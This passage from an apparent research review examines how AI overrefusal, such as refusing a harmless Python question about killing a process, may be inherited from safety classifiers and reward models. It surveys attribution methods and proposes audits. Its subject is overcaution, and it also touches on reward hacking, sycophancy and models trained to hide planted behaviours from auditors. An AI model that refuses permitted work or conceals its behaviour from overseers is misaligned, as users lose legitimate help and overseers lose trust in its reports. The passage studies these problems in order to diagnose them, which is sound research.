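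X holds the activations of 75 sparse-autoencoder features on several thousand prompts. Y is the log-probability that the model begins its response with "I can't", I is the identity matrix, and λ keeps the weights small. The result, W, has one weight per feature. A feature with a positive weight, such as one for requests about fraud, would predict refusal.

The researchers took 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 harmless prompts with answers. For each pair, they simulated one training step from the original model and calculated the change in W. A pair can change W by altering how the model represents the prompts (X) or how likely it is to refuse them (Y).

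The rule is a rough description of the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6 per cent accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would score 68.0. Its margin over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it scored 63.9 per cent against 50. Identifying refusals by the phrase "I can't" also misses about 12 per cent of them.

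Some of the changes look like early signs of overrefusal. One training pair contains a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As intended, it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. But it also strengthened the link for two other features, one labelled as figurative aggression and the other as trivia and "benign productivity queries". A programmer's question about killing a process could plausibly activate either of these two. Another feature responds to requests about religious and ethnic groups. All 200 pairs pushed it towards refusal, including the harmless ones with proper answers, so part of that shift may have little to do with the pairs' content.

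Habibi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the pairs, with and without those whose main effect seemed misdirected. A language model judged its responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Without pairs flagged by a numerical rule | 96 | 36 |
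| Without pairs a person judged misdirected | 96 | 28 |

The numerical rule prevented refusals of only two harmless prompts. The better result required a person to compare each flagged pair with the features it had affected. It is also uncertain how much of the improvement came from choosing the right pairs, because no test removed the same number of pairs at random. The filtered sets differed in size and in their balance of harmful and harmless pairs, and each result comes from a single run.

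### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, mainly studied whether models decline questions that nobody can answer, then repeated the experiment on safety refusals with Olmo 2 7B. The target *f* was the average log-likelihood of refusals to 300 harmful prompts. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence on that target and took the top 1,600, or 2.5 per cent. In separate runs they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with stock refusals or stock statements of compliance, retraining the model each time. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen examples.

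Higher scores are better in both columns. HarmBench tests responses to harmful requests, and a low XSTest score is meant to indicate overrefusal.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Selection | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Deleted | Most influential | 82.5 | 47.2 |
| Deleted | Random | 80.6 | 60.0 |
| Weight doubled | Most influential | 81.6 | 53.6 |
| Weight doubled | Random | 85.3 | 52.4 |
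| Rewritten as refusals | Most influential | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 84.4 | 50.4 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Most influential | 41.6 | 25.2 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Random | 63.1 | 44.4 |

If the top 1,600 examples had caused much of the overrefusal, deleting them should have raised the XSTest score. Instead, the score fell by 4.4 points, while deleting random examples raised it by 8.4. The drop amounts to only 11 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and could be noise, but the predicted improvement did not appear. In the main experiments on unanswerable questions, deletion and reweighting gave similarly erratic results on four models, whatever weight the researchers chose.

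Rewriting had much larger effects. Turning the influential examples into refusals halved the XSTest score, while doing the same to random examples hardly changed it. Influence scores can evidently identify prompts where a new response would have a strong effect, even if the original response had little. In pipelines where a guard flags answers and the developers replace them, a few false alarms on such prompts could therefore do far more damage than the same number spread at random.

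The XSTest figures need some caution, since the score fell just as far when the new responses expressed compliance. If the score measured only willingness to answer, it should have risen. The stock responses were phrases like "I am fully ready to comply" with no actual answer, so the model may have learned to give empty replies. WildGuard judged the responses for both benchmarks, and its errors could also have affected the scores.

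Rosser, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, had more success with deletion, but mainly for refusal. They fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, scored the examples with gradients, probes and a language-model judge, and removed up to a quarter of them. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent didn't stop the model from telling users "Your feelings are valid", even though fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained the relevant words. Refusal was the main exception, and it came back when the researchers added the examples with the highest refusal scores to a dataset of coding problems.

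The results may differ from those of Luo and colleagues partly because removing 10 or 25 per cent of the data takes out many more refusals than removing 2.5 per cent. Refusals are also easy for a judge to recognise. Neither experiment separates the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests from those that make it refuse harmless ones, and the toy model suggests they may be the same examples.

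### Attribution on preference labels

Influence functions also work on reward models. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of Anthropic's preference data. They flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to wrongly favour a longer response in one version, and 4.17 per cent to wrongly favour a flattering one in another. The target *f* was the reward model's loss on a small validation set free of the bias, so a high score marked a pair that made the reward model worse.

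The scores separated flipped pairs from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. AUC is the chance that a flipped pair scores higher than an unflipped one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the original labels, people judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

To look for the "kill" error, an auditor could build a validation set of harmless "kill" prompts, each pairing a preferred answer with a rejected refusal. As few as 50 pairs might be enough, because Min and colleagues found that number sufficient for length and flattery biases. The pairs should resemble the training data, since a validation set from a different source lowered the AUC to 0.62. Correctly labelled refusals of real threats are a harder problem. They would also get high scores, because they too teach the reward model to favour refusing when "kill"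 appears, so someone would still have to check which labels were wrong.

This kind of search works best when a limited number of examples cause the behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes such a case. During preference training, Olmo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire's researchers used probes to find the preference pairs responsible, and retraining without those pairs significantly reduced the behaviour.

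*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used the same kind of filter to remove up to 60,000 of Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs, but this had only a weak effect on sycophancy. An inspection found no pair with an obvious example of it. The tendency seems to come from small differences between the preferred and rejected responses across the whole dataset. Overrefusal could spread in the same way if, for example, the preferred responses were usually a little more cautious. Attribution would then give tiny scores to thousands of pairs, so no short list of pairs would explain the overrefusal.

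Forecasts for a whole dataset may be more reliable in such cases. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* predicted which behaviours a preference dataset would strengthen or weaken, and these predictions matched the trained model with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

### When the policy writes its own data

Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder because the policy generates its own training responses, called rollouts, and each update changes what it generates next. This breaks the usual assumption of a fixed dataset, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence*. Their method looks only at the latest batch of rollouts and scores each one by the product of its gradient and the target's gradient. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also uses approximate attribution to filter each batch while a language model trains.

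In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow a rollout's effect further into training. Removing a rollout would change both the parameters that later updates start from and the later rollouts themselves. In their tests, the change in parameters mattered far more. They checked their scores on two simulated robots by removing groups of samples and retraining. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.2, which is better than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14 but still low.

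They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Removing rollouts with harmful estimated influence made training more than three times as fast. This setup includes both a classifier and a policy trained on its scores, the two ends of the chain discussed here. But the attribution target is derived from the reward, so the method treats the classifier's scores as correct. If the classifier penalised a harmless sentence about gay people, filtering rollouts this way would help the policy learn that penalty sooner.

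Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. A short round of fine-tuning first taught a small Qwen model to connect the nonsense word "QZXBT" with another, "frobnitz". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of GRPO, the model received a bonus for some of the responses that contained "QZXBT". In an earlier, very similar setup, retraining without the rewarded rollouts cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts made no difference. The cause was therefore real and fairly concentrated, which should make it easier to find than a classifier's slight bias against "kill".

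Gradient methods still couldn't find it reliably. About 38 to 42 per cent of the rollouts they ranked highest were correct, compared with 9 per cent by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone did just as well without any information about the behaviour. Both mainly identified the steps in which the model had learned something. Within groups of responses to the same prompt, attribution had AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs, after correcting for fluency. The second run's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a new sample of responses from its model. Nautiyal had to generate new responses for this test because the training logs had stored only hashes (short codes computed from the text).

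More encouragingly, the gradient of the nonsense word alone, measured where the word occurred in real responses, pointed in a consistent direction in all three runs. The gradient of a refusal's opening words might be similarly consistent, but the experiment covered only one artificial word.

### From a refusal back to a classifier

Suppose a guard labelled the preference pairs, a reward model learned from them, and the policy then learned to refuse the Python question. Tracing the refusal back takes two attributions. The first finds the rollouts that made the policy more likely to refuse, and the second finds the preference pairs behind those rollouts' rewards. In principle, the two combine by the chain rule. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for rollout *i*, the influence of a preference pair *z* on the refusal is

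Σᵢ (∂*f*/∂*r*ᵢ) × Iᵢ(*z*)

The first factor measures how much the refusal depends on that reward. The second is the pair's influence on that reward, which comes from applying the earlier formula to the reward model with *r*ᵢ as the target.

Suppose the Python question has just two rollouts, an apology and an answer. Each extra point of reward for the apology raises the log-odds of refusing by 2, and each extra point for the answer lowers them by 2. If removing one preference pair would lower the apology's reward by 0.01 and raise the answer's by 0.02, the log-odds of refusing would change by 2 × (−0.01) − 2 × 0.02 = −0.06.

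This sum assumes that the policy would have written the same rollouts under the changed rewards, which becomes less likely the longer training runs. Each term is also the product of two uncertain estimates. If the policy's refusals depend on 10,000 rollouts and each reward depends slightly on 100,000 pairs, the sum has a billion terms, most close to zero and many with the wrong sign.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) is the closest published attempt. It applied influence functions to each stage of training from human feedback. For reinforcement learning, it took a shortcut, using the reward model's loss on the preference pairs in place of the policy's own objective. This traces the effect of the pairs on the reward model and assumes that the policy changes accordingly. It leaves out the rollouts, where training might amplify an error in the reward or leave the policy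 unaffected by it. The tests covered toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy, but not overrefusal.

Even a perfect calculation would only identify preference pairs. Connecting those pairs to a classifier requires a record of who or what labelled each one, and public datasets vary in what they record. Olmo 3's developers documented how they made each part of their preference data, which let the sycophancy researchers test the parts separately. The sycophancy rate reached 35 per cent when they trained on pairs that preferred a large Qwen model's responses to a small one's, but was 0.6 per cent when they reversed the preferences. They couldn't analyse the older Tülu 3 data in the same way because it doesn't identify the model that wrote each response.

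A useful record of a safety classifier's decisions would list the classifier's name and version, along with its score and the threshold for each item. It would also need to include the rejected items, because an attribution method that ranks only the remaining examples can't find a good answer that the classifier wrongly removed. If the developer kept that answer, the influence formula could estimate the effect of putting it back.

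Some pipelines need fewer attribution steps. With direct preference optimisation, a refusal can be attributed directly to the preference pairs. When a classifier supplies the reward itself, a log of its scores replaces the second attribution, but the right rollouts still have to be found. Even in these simpler cases, no published work appears to trace a needless refusal back to a named classifier's error.

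## Testing whether a shortcut was inherited

Data attribution traces a refusal back through records that few developers keep. Developers can instead run experiments that compare a guard's mistakes with the policy's, or change the guard and retrain. The table lists the results to expect from five such tests under each cause of overrefusal. No published study appears to have run any of them in full on overrefusal.

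| Test | Inherited shortcut | Reward asymmetry | Policy-side shortcut | Closest work on overrefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run counterfactual pairs through guard, reward model and policy | All three react to the same cues | Policy treats both versions alike | Policy reacts to cues in its refusal examples, whether or not the guard does | Tests of one stage at a time |
| Compare the policy's errors with those of its own guard and an unused guard | More overlap with its own guard | Similar overlap with both | Similar overlap with both | None |
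| Train the same policy with different guards | Refused prompts follow each guard's errors | Total refusals may change, but not by cue | Little change | Refusal totals for a few judges |
| Correct the guard on one cue and retrain | Fewer refusals for that cue only | Little change | Little change | None |
| Vary the share of labels that come from the guard | More refusals for the guard's cues | More refusals of all kinds | Little change | None |

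### Counterfactual pairs at every stage

An auditor needs pairs of harmless prompts, like the "kill" and "stop" questions, for a range of cues, and people to check that both prompts in each pair are harmless. Pattern searches like Ravuru and Srivastava's could suggest cues to try. For each pair, the auditor measures how much the cue changes the guard's harm score, the gap between the reward model's score for an answer and its score for an apology, and the share of the policy's sampled replies that are refusals.

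The choice of cues matters more than the number of pairs. Suppose a guard overreacts to "kill" and to "dump" (as in "database dump") but handles "shoot" correctly. Suppose also that the harmful prompts in the policy's refusal examples often contain "kill" and "shoot" but almost never "dump". If the policy inherited the guard's shortcut, it should needlessly refuse harmless prompts containing "kill" or "dump", whereas if it learned a shortcut from its own refusal examples, it should needlessly refuse those containing "kill" or "shoot". Testing only "kill", the obvious choice, therefore can't distinguish the two causes.

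The result can be very clear when a model has learned a single strong shortcut. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained small models to favour whichever answer was option A, then moved a harmful option between positions without changing its text. The most susceptible model chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. The original model and one trained without the bias almost never chose it in either position, which ties the effect to the biased training.

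If a guard and a policy react the same way, that is weaker evidence that the policy inherited a shortcut, because both could have started with the similarity between harmful and borderline prompts that Lu and colleagues found in base models.

### The error-agreement test

This test uses ordinary benign prompts and needs no retraining. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 benign prompts through a trained policy and the guard used in its training. The guard flags 20 per cent of them and the policy refuses 15 per cent. If the two kinds of error were independent, both would occur on 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 per cent, of the prompts, but the developer finds that both occur on 9 per cent. A second guard, which also flags 20 per cent but had no part in the training, overlaps with the policy on 7 per cent. Only 2 of the 6 extra points are therefore specific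 to the training guard, so the developer can't attribute all 6 to inheritance.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap between two models that both accept false claims. The same algebra applies here:

overlap = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, ρ is 0.42 for the training guard and 0.28 for the control.

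The overlap can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, so the guards need similar flag rates for a fair comparison. If the control flagged only 10 per cent of the prompts, chance alone would give an overlap of 1.5 per cent instead of 3 per cent. The developer can usually match the rates by moving the control's threshold.

The test also needs many prompts. Suppose it uses 1,000 and, among those refused, both guards flag 55, only the training guard flags 35, and only the control flags 15. The gap of 20 prompts has a standard error of about √50, or 7, so it is unlikely to be chance. With 250 prompts, the size of XSTest's harmless set, the same proportions would give a gap of 5 and a standard error of 3.5, so the gap could easily be chance.

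Even a precise figure of 2 points would not measure all of the inheritance, because the test can detect only errors peculiar to the training guard. If both guards overreact to "kill" and the policy learned this from the training guard, the policy's errors will overlap with those of both guards, and the subtraction will remove a shortcut that was inherited.

The test can also suggest inheritance where there was none, because the training guard may resemble the policy more than the control does if they share a base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a difference between base models was still visible in some reward models after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison on the policy as it was before training. If the gap was already 2 points then, the training didn't create it.

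### Errors that unrelated judges share

The control guard is necessary because separately developed models make many of the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked whether other guards also missed the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of them and WildGuard passed 16. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama Guard 3 would have confidently passed about 3 and, by the same calculation, WildGuard about 4.

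These errors are misses, and guards may share more or fewer false alarms. Some of the responses may also be hard for anyone to classify. When two people labelled 200 responses from Lee and colleagues' training runs, their agreement was poor (Cohen's kappa of 0.21), and they never agreed that a confident miss was harmful.

Similar overlaps appear outside safety. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. As guards improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike, which would make inheritance harder to detect.

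Using several control guards helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset, so matching prompts for difficulty wouldn't remove most of the errors the judges share.

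A control from a different model family does not solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted differed less, at 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them, because the correlation accounted for only about half of the overlap.

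### Training the same policy with different guards

A stronger design is to train one copy of the policy with guard A and another with guard B, then measure how much each policy overlaps with each guard. The percentages are again invented.

| | Overlap with guard A | Overlap with guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with A | 9 | 7 |
| Policy trained with B | 8 | 8 |

The result is (9 − 7) − (8 − 8), or 2 points. If the second row had also been 9 and 7, the result would be zero, and the developer would conclude that guard A's mistakes are just more like those of any policy. Subtracting the second row's difference removes this difference between the guards, which the error-agreement test with a single policy can't do.

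*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) is the closest published experiment, though it concerns factual questions, not safety. Language models acted as judges and rewarded other models for answers the judges accepted as correct, so a judge with a blind spot sometimes rewarded a wrong answer. After training, a model was more likely to answer new questions on which only its own judge would have rewarded the wrong answer. The measured effect was −0.15, with an interval from −0.24 to −0.06, and had the expected sign in 18 of 20 pairs of judges. A policy can evidently inherit a particular judge's errors and apply them to questions it never saw in training.

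The same paper gives a reason to expect the effect to be small. The researchers trained a simple probe on the untrained model's internal activity to predict which new questions the trained model would refuse. A probe that used the judge's verdicts reached an AUC of 0.93, while one that used no information from the judge reached 0.90. Information about the judge raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.04 in every combination tested, but most of the pattern was predictable from the policy alone. If safety training works the same way, replacing a guard would change only a small share of the prompts that a policy refuses.

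Lee and colleagues' runs with different judges come closest to this test for overrefusal, but the paper reports only how often each policy refused, not whether it refused the prompts that its judge wrongly flagged. When WildGuard replaced Jev, it took over judging refusals as well as harm, so two things changed at once.

Totals are also too noisy for a study of this size. Across the six Llama conditions, the gaps between seeds on OR-Bench-Hard imply a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two guards with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 30 runs per guard. Each run took about six hours on one GPU, so the experiment would need fewer than 400 GPU-hours, which an academic group could easily manage. Comparing refusals prompt by prompt should need fewer runs.

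Replacing one guard with another can also change how easily any trait passes to the policy. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied hidden traits that a judge passes to a student model through its scores. It changed only the judge, keeping the student, seeds and training recipe the same, and found that transfer weakened when the judge and student were different models. A policy might therefore inherit less from guard B merely because B has a different base model, so both guards should start from the same one.

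### Correcting one cue and retraining

If the policy learned from its guard to refuse harmless prompts containing "kill", correcting the guard on that word and repeating the training should reduce those refusals. Refusals of harmless prompts containing "shoot" should stay about the same. This is the most direct of the tests, and it works even when every available guard has the same shortcut.

*BiasReducer* did this for style. It trained each of two policies twice, once with a reward model and once with a version edited to rely less on superficial attributes. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the answers for unnecessary verbosity. For Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 0.53 before training to 0.74 with the original reward model, but only to 0.58 with the edited one. For a small Llama model, it rose from 0.66 to 0.70 with the original and fell to 0.55 with the edited one. Most of Qwen's added verbosity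 therefore seems to have come from the biases that the edit reduced.

A version for overrefusal would need a second corrected guard as a control. Fine-tuning a guard on harmless "kill" prompts can also make it more lenient in general, which would itself make the policy refuse less. *RewardExplainer* deals with a similar problem by comparing its targeted training data with an equal amount of general preference data. For overrefusal, the control guard could learn from the same number of harmless prompts without violent words.

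Corrections can have side effects that this control would miss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long responses while training a Llama model against a reward model. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The researchers argue that suppressing one cue redirects training towards others that correlate with it, and they prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't reveal this. None of the 30 published bias repairs they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another cue.

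A guard corrected for relying on "kill" might similarly start to rely on "terminate". The developer would see fewer refusals of "kill" prompts and conclude that the repair had worked, even though total overrefusal had stayed the same. Measuring refusals across many cues in the newly trained policy's own responses would reveal the substitution.

Reducing a reward model's biases can itself cause overrefusal. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reduced these biases by reweighting the model's training data. The version that improved most on the hard part of a general benchmark gained 14.2 points there but did much worse on the safety questions meant to detect overrefusal. An alternative version gained 10.2 points on the hard part.

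### Varying the share of guard labels

A developer can also leave the guard unchanged and vary the share of preference pairs it labels, with careful people labelling the rest. The prompts, responses and total number of pairs stay the same. If the shortcut comes from the guard, refusals of "kill" prompts should rise as the guard labels more of the pairs.

However, the rise may not be gradual. The labeller in the earlier example flips 80 per cent of labels on harmless "kill" prompts, where the answer should beat the apology 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the reward model's best fit for these prompts and the optimal policy's refusal rate, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that refuses 5 per cent of the time.

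| Share of labels from the guard | Answer's win rate | Answer's lead in reward | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 74% | 1.05 | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 58% | 0.32 | 0.2% |
| 75% | 42% | −0.32 | 57% |
| 100% | 26% | −1.05 | over 99.9% |

A developer who stopped at 50 per cent would find almost no refusals and might conclude that the guard was not at fault, even though the answer's lead had already fallen by 85 per cent. Measuring the reward model as well as the policy avoids this mistake. It also helps to identify a reward asymmetry, which would shrink the lead on "stop" prompts too.

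Shuieh and colleagues planted patterns in their data and varied the share affected, but the patterns did not come from a classifier, and the experiment measured accuracy rather than overrefusal. The main practical obstacle is getting human labels free of the guard's shortcut, since crowdworkers may also be wary of the word "kill".

A planted error would avoid this problem. *ErrOPD* (2026) used one to study whether a student model picks up mistakes from a teacher whose outputs guide its training. The task was to score eight items, and the researchers cut off the last item in about 20 per cent of the teachers' training examples. The teachers stopped early in 19 to 22 per cent of their outputs. Before learning from them, the students did so in at most one output in 808. If a student later stops early much more often, the teacher is the obvious source.

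To test for inherited overrefusal, a developer could train a guard to flag harmless prompts containing a neutral word, such as "kettle", and leave the word out of every harmful prompt. Neither pretraining nor correct refusal examples would teach the policy to refuse questions about kettles. If a policy trained with this guard refused them and a policy trained with an unaltered guard did not, that would be strong evidence that a shortcut can pass from guard to policy. The test would not show how often real guards' errors are passed on this way.

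### Looking inside the policy

The tests so far treat the policy as a black box, but researchers can also look for the internal features that produce a refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B represent harm and refusal with separate features. Suppressing the harm features on harmful prompts also weakened the downstream refusal features. The probability of refusing, measured by the chance that the reply begins with "I", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04.

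This separation suggests a test for reward asymmetry. If the Python question activates features for violence, and suppressing them makes the policy answer, the policy refused because of the cue. If the refusal features are active without any sign of harm, a general tendency to refuse is the more likely cause. The test can't distinguish inherited shortcuts from policy-side ones, because both would probably activate the violence features.

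Activating refusal features can be enough to cause overrefusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) set groups of refusal-related features in Gemma 2 9B to the levels they have during real refusals. The model then refused 8 of 50 benign questions with one group and 7 of 50 with another, but none in 150 trials with random features. In one reply, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish because "Learning a language is a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor." The experiment forced these features on, so it doesn't show how often they cause needless refusals in normal use.

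Not every direction linked to refusal is specific to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model along several such directions and found that refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together. The gap between the two refusal rates varied by direction at moderate steering strengths but nearly vanished at high ones. A test at a single high strength could therefore make quite different mechanisms look the same.

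Interpreting individual features is harder still. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that most of the features they identified as necessary for refusal had labels about programming or punctuation, not harm. Some features were inactive until the researchers suppressed others, then took over the role of the suppressed ones. A feature labelled "programming" that is active on the Python question could therefore help cause a refusal or merely reflect the topic. If switching off one violence feature has no effect, that doesn't rule out the cue as a cause either, because a dormant feature may have replaced it.

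No published study appears to have compared these features in policies trained with different guards. If only the policy trained with the faulty guard gained a link between "kill" and refusal, that would be evidence that it inherited the shortcut. Without such a comparison, researchers can use internal features to study how a policy refuses, but they can't tell where it learned to do so.

### Blind audits with a known answer

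Researchers can also use planted behaviours to test the auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent that didn't know what to look for then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

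The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which had another model generate many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did less well than the best prompting tools, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. The agent succeeded more often when researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it than when they had trained the model on examples of it. Training on examples is closer to how a policy would acquire a refusal habit.

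Widespread overrefusal should be easier to find than a secret loyalty, because it appears in ordinary replies and the model hasn't been trained to hide it. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which are just as visible. A habit of refusing only prompts with an unusual cue would be harder to find, since the auditor has to think of the cue first. *AuditBench* doesn't test the further step of identifying the guard as the source.

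An audit that finds a planted "kettle" error every time could still miss most of the shortcuts that a guard has picked up from ordinary training data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested a method for finding spurious features in preference data. The method caught planted tokens and flagged none of 112 genuine measures of quality. But its statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 criteria that the researchers already knew were spurious, and it relied on a separate judgement of what each criterion measured to catch the others.
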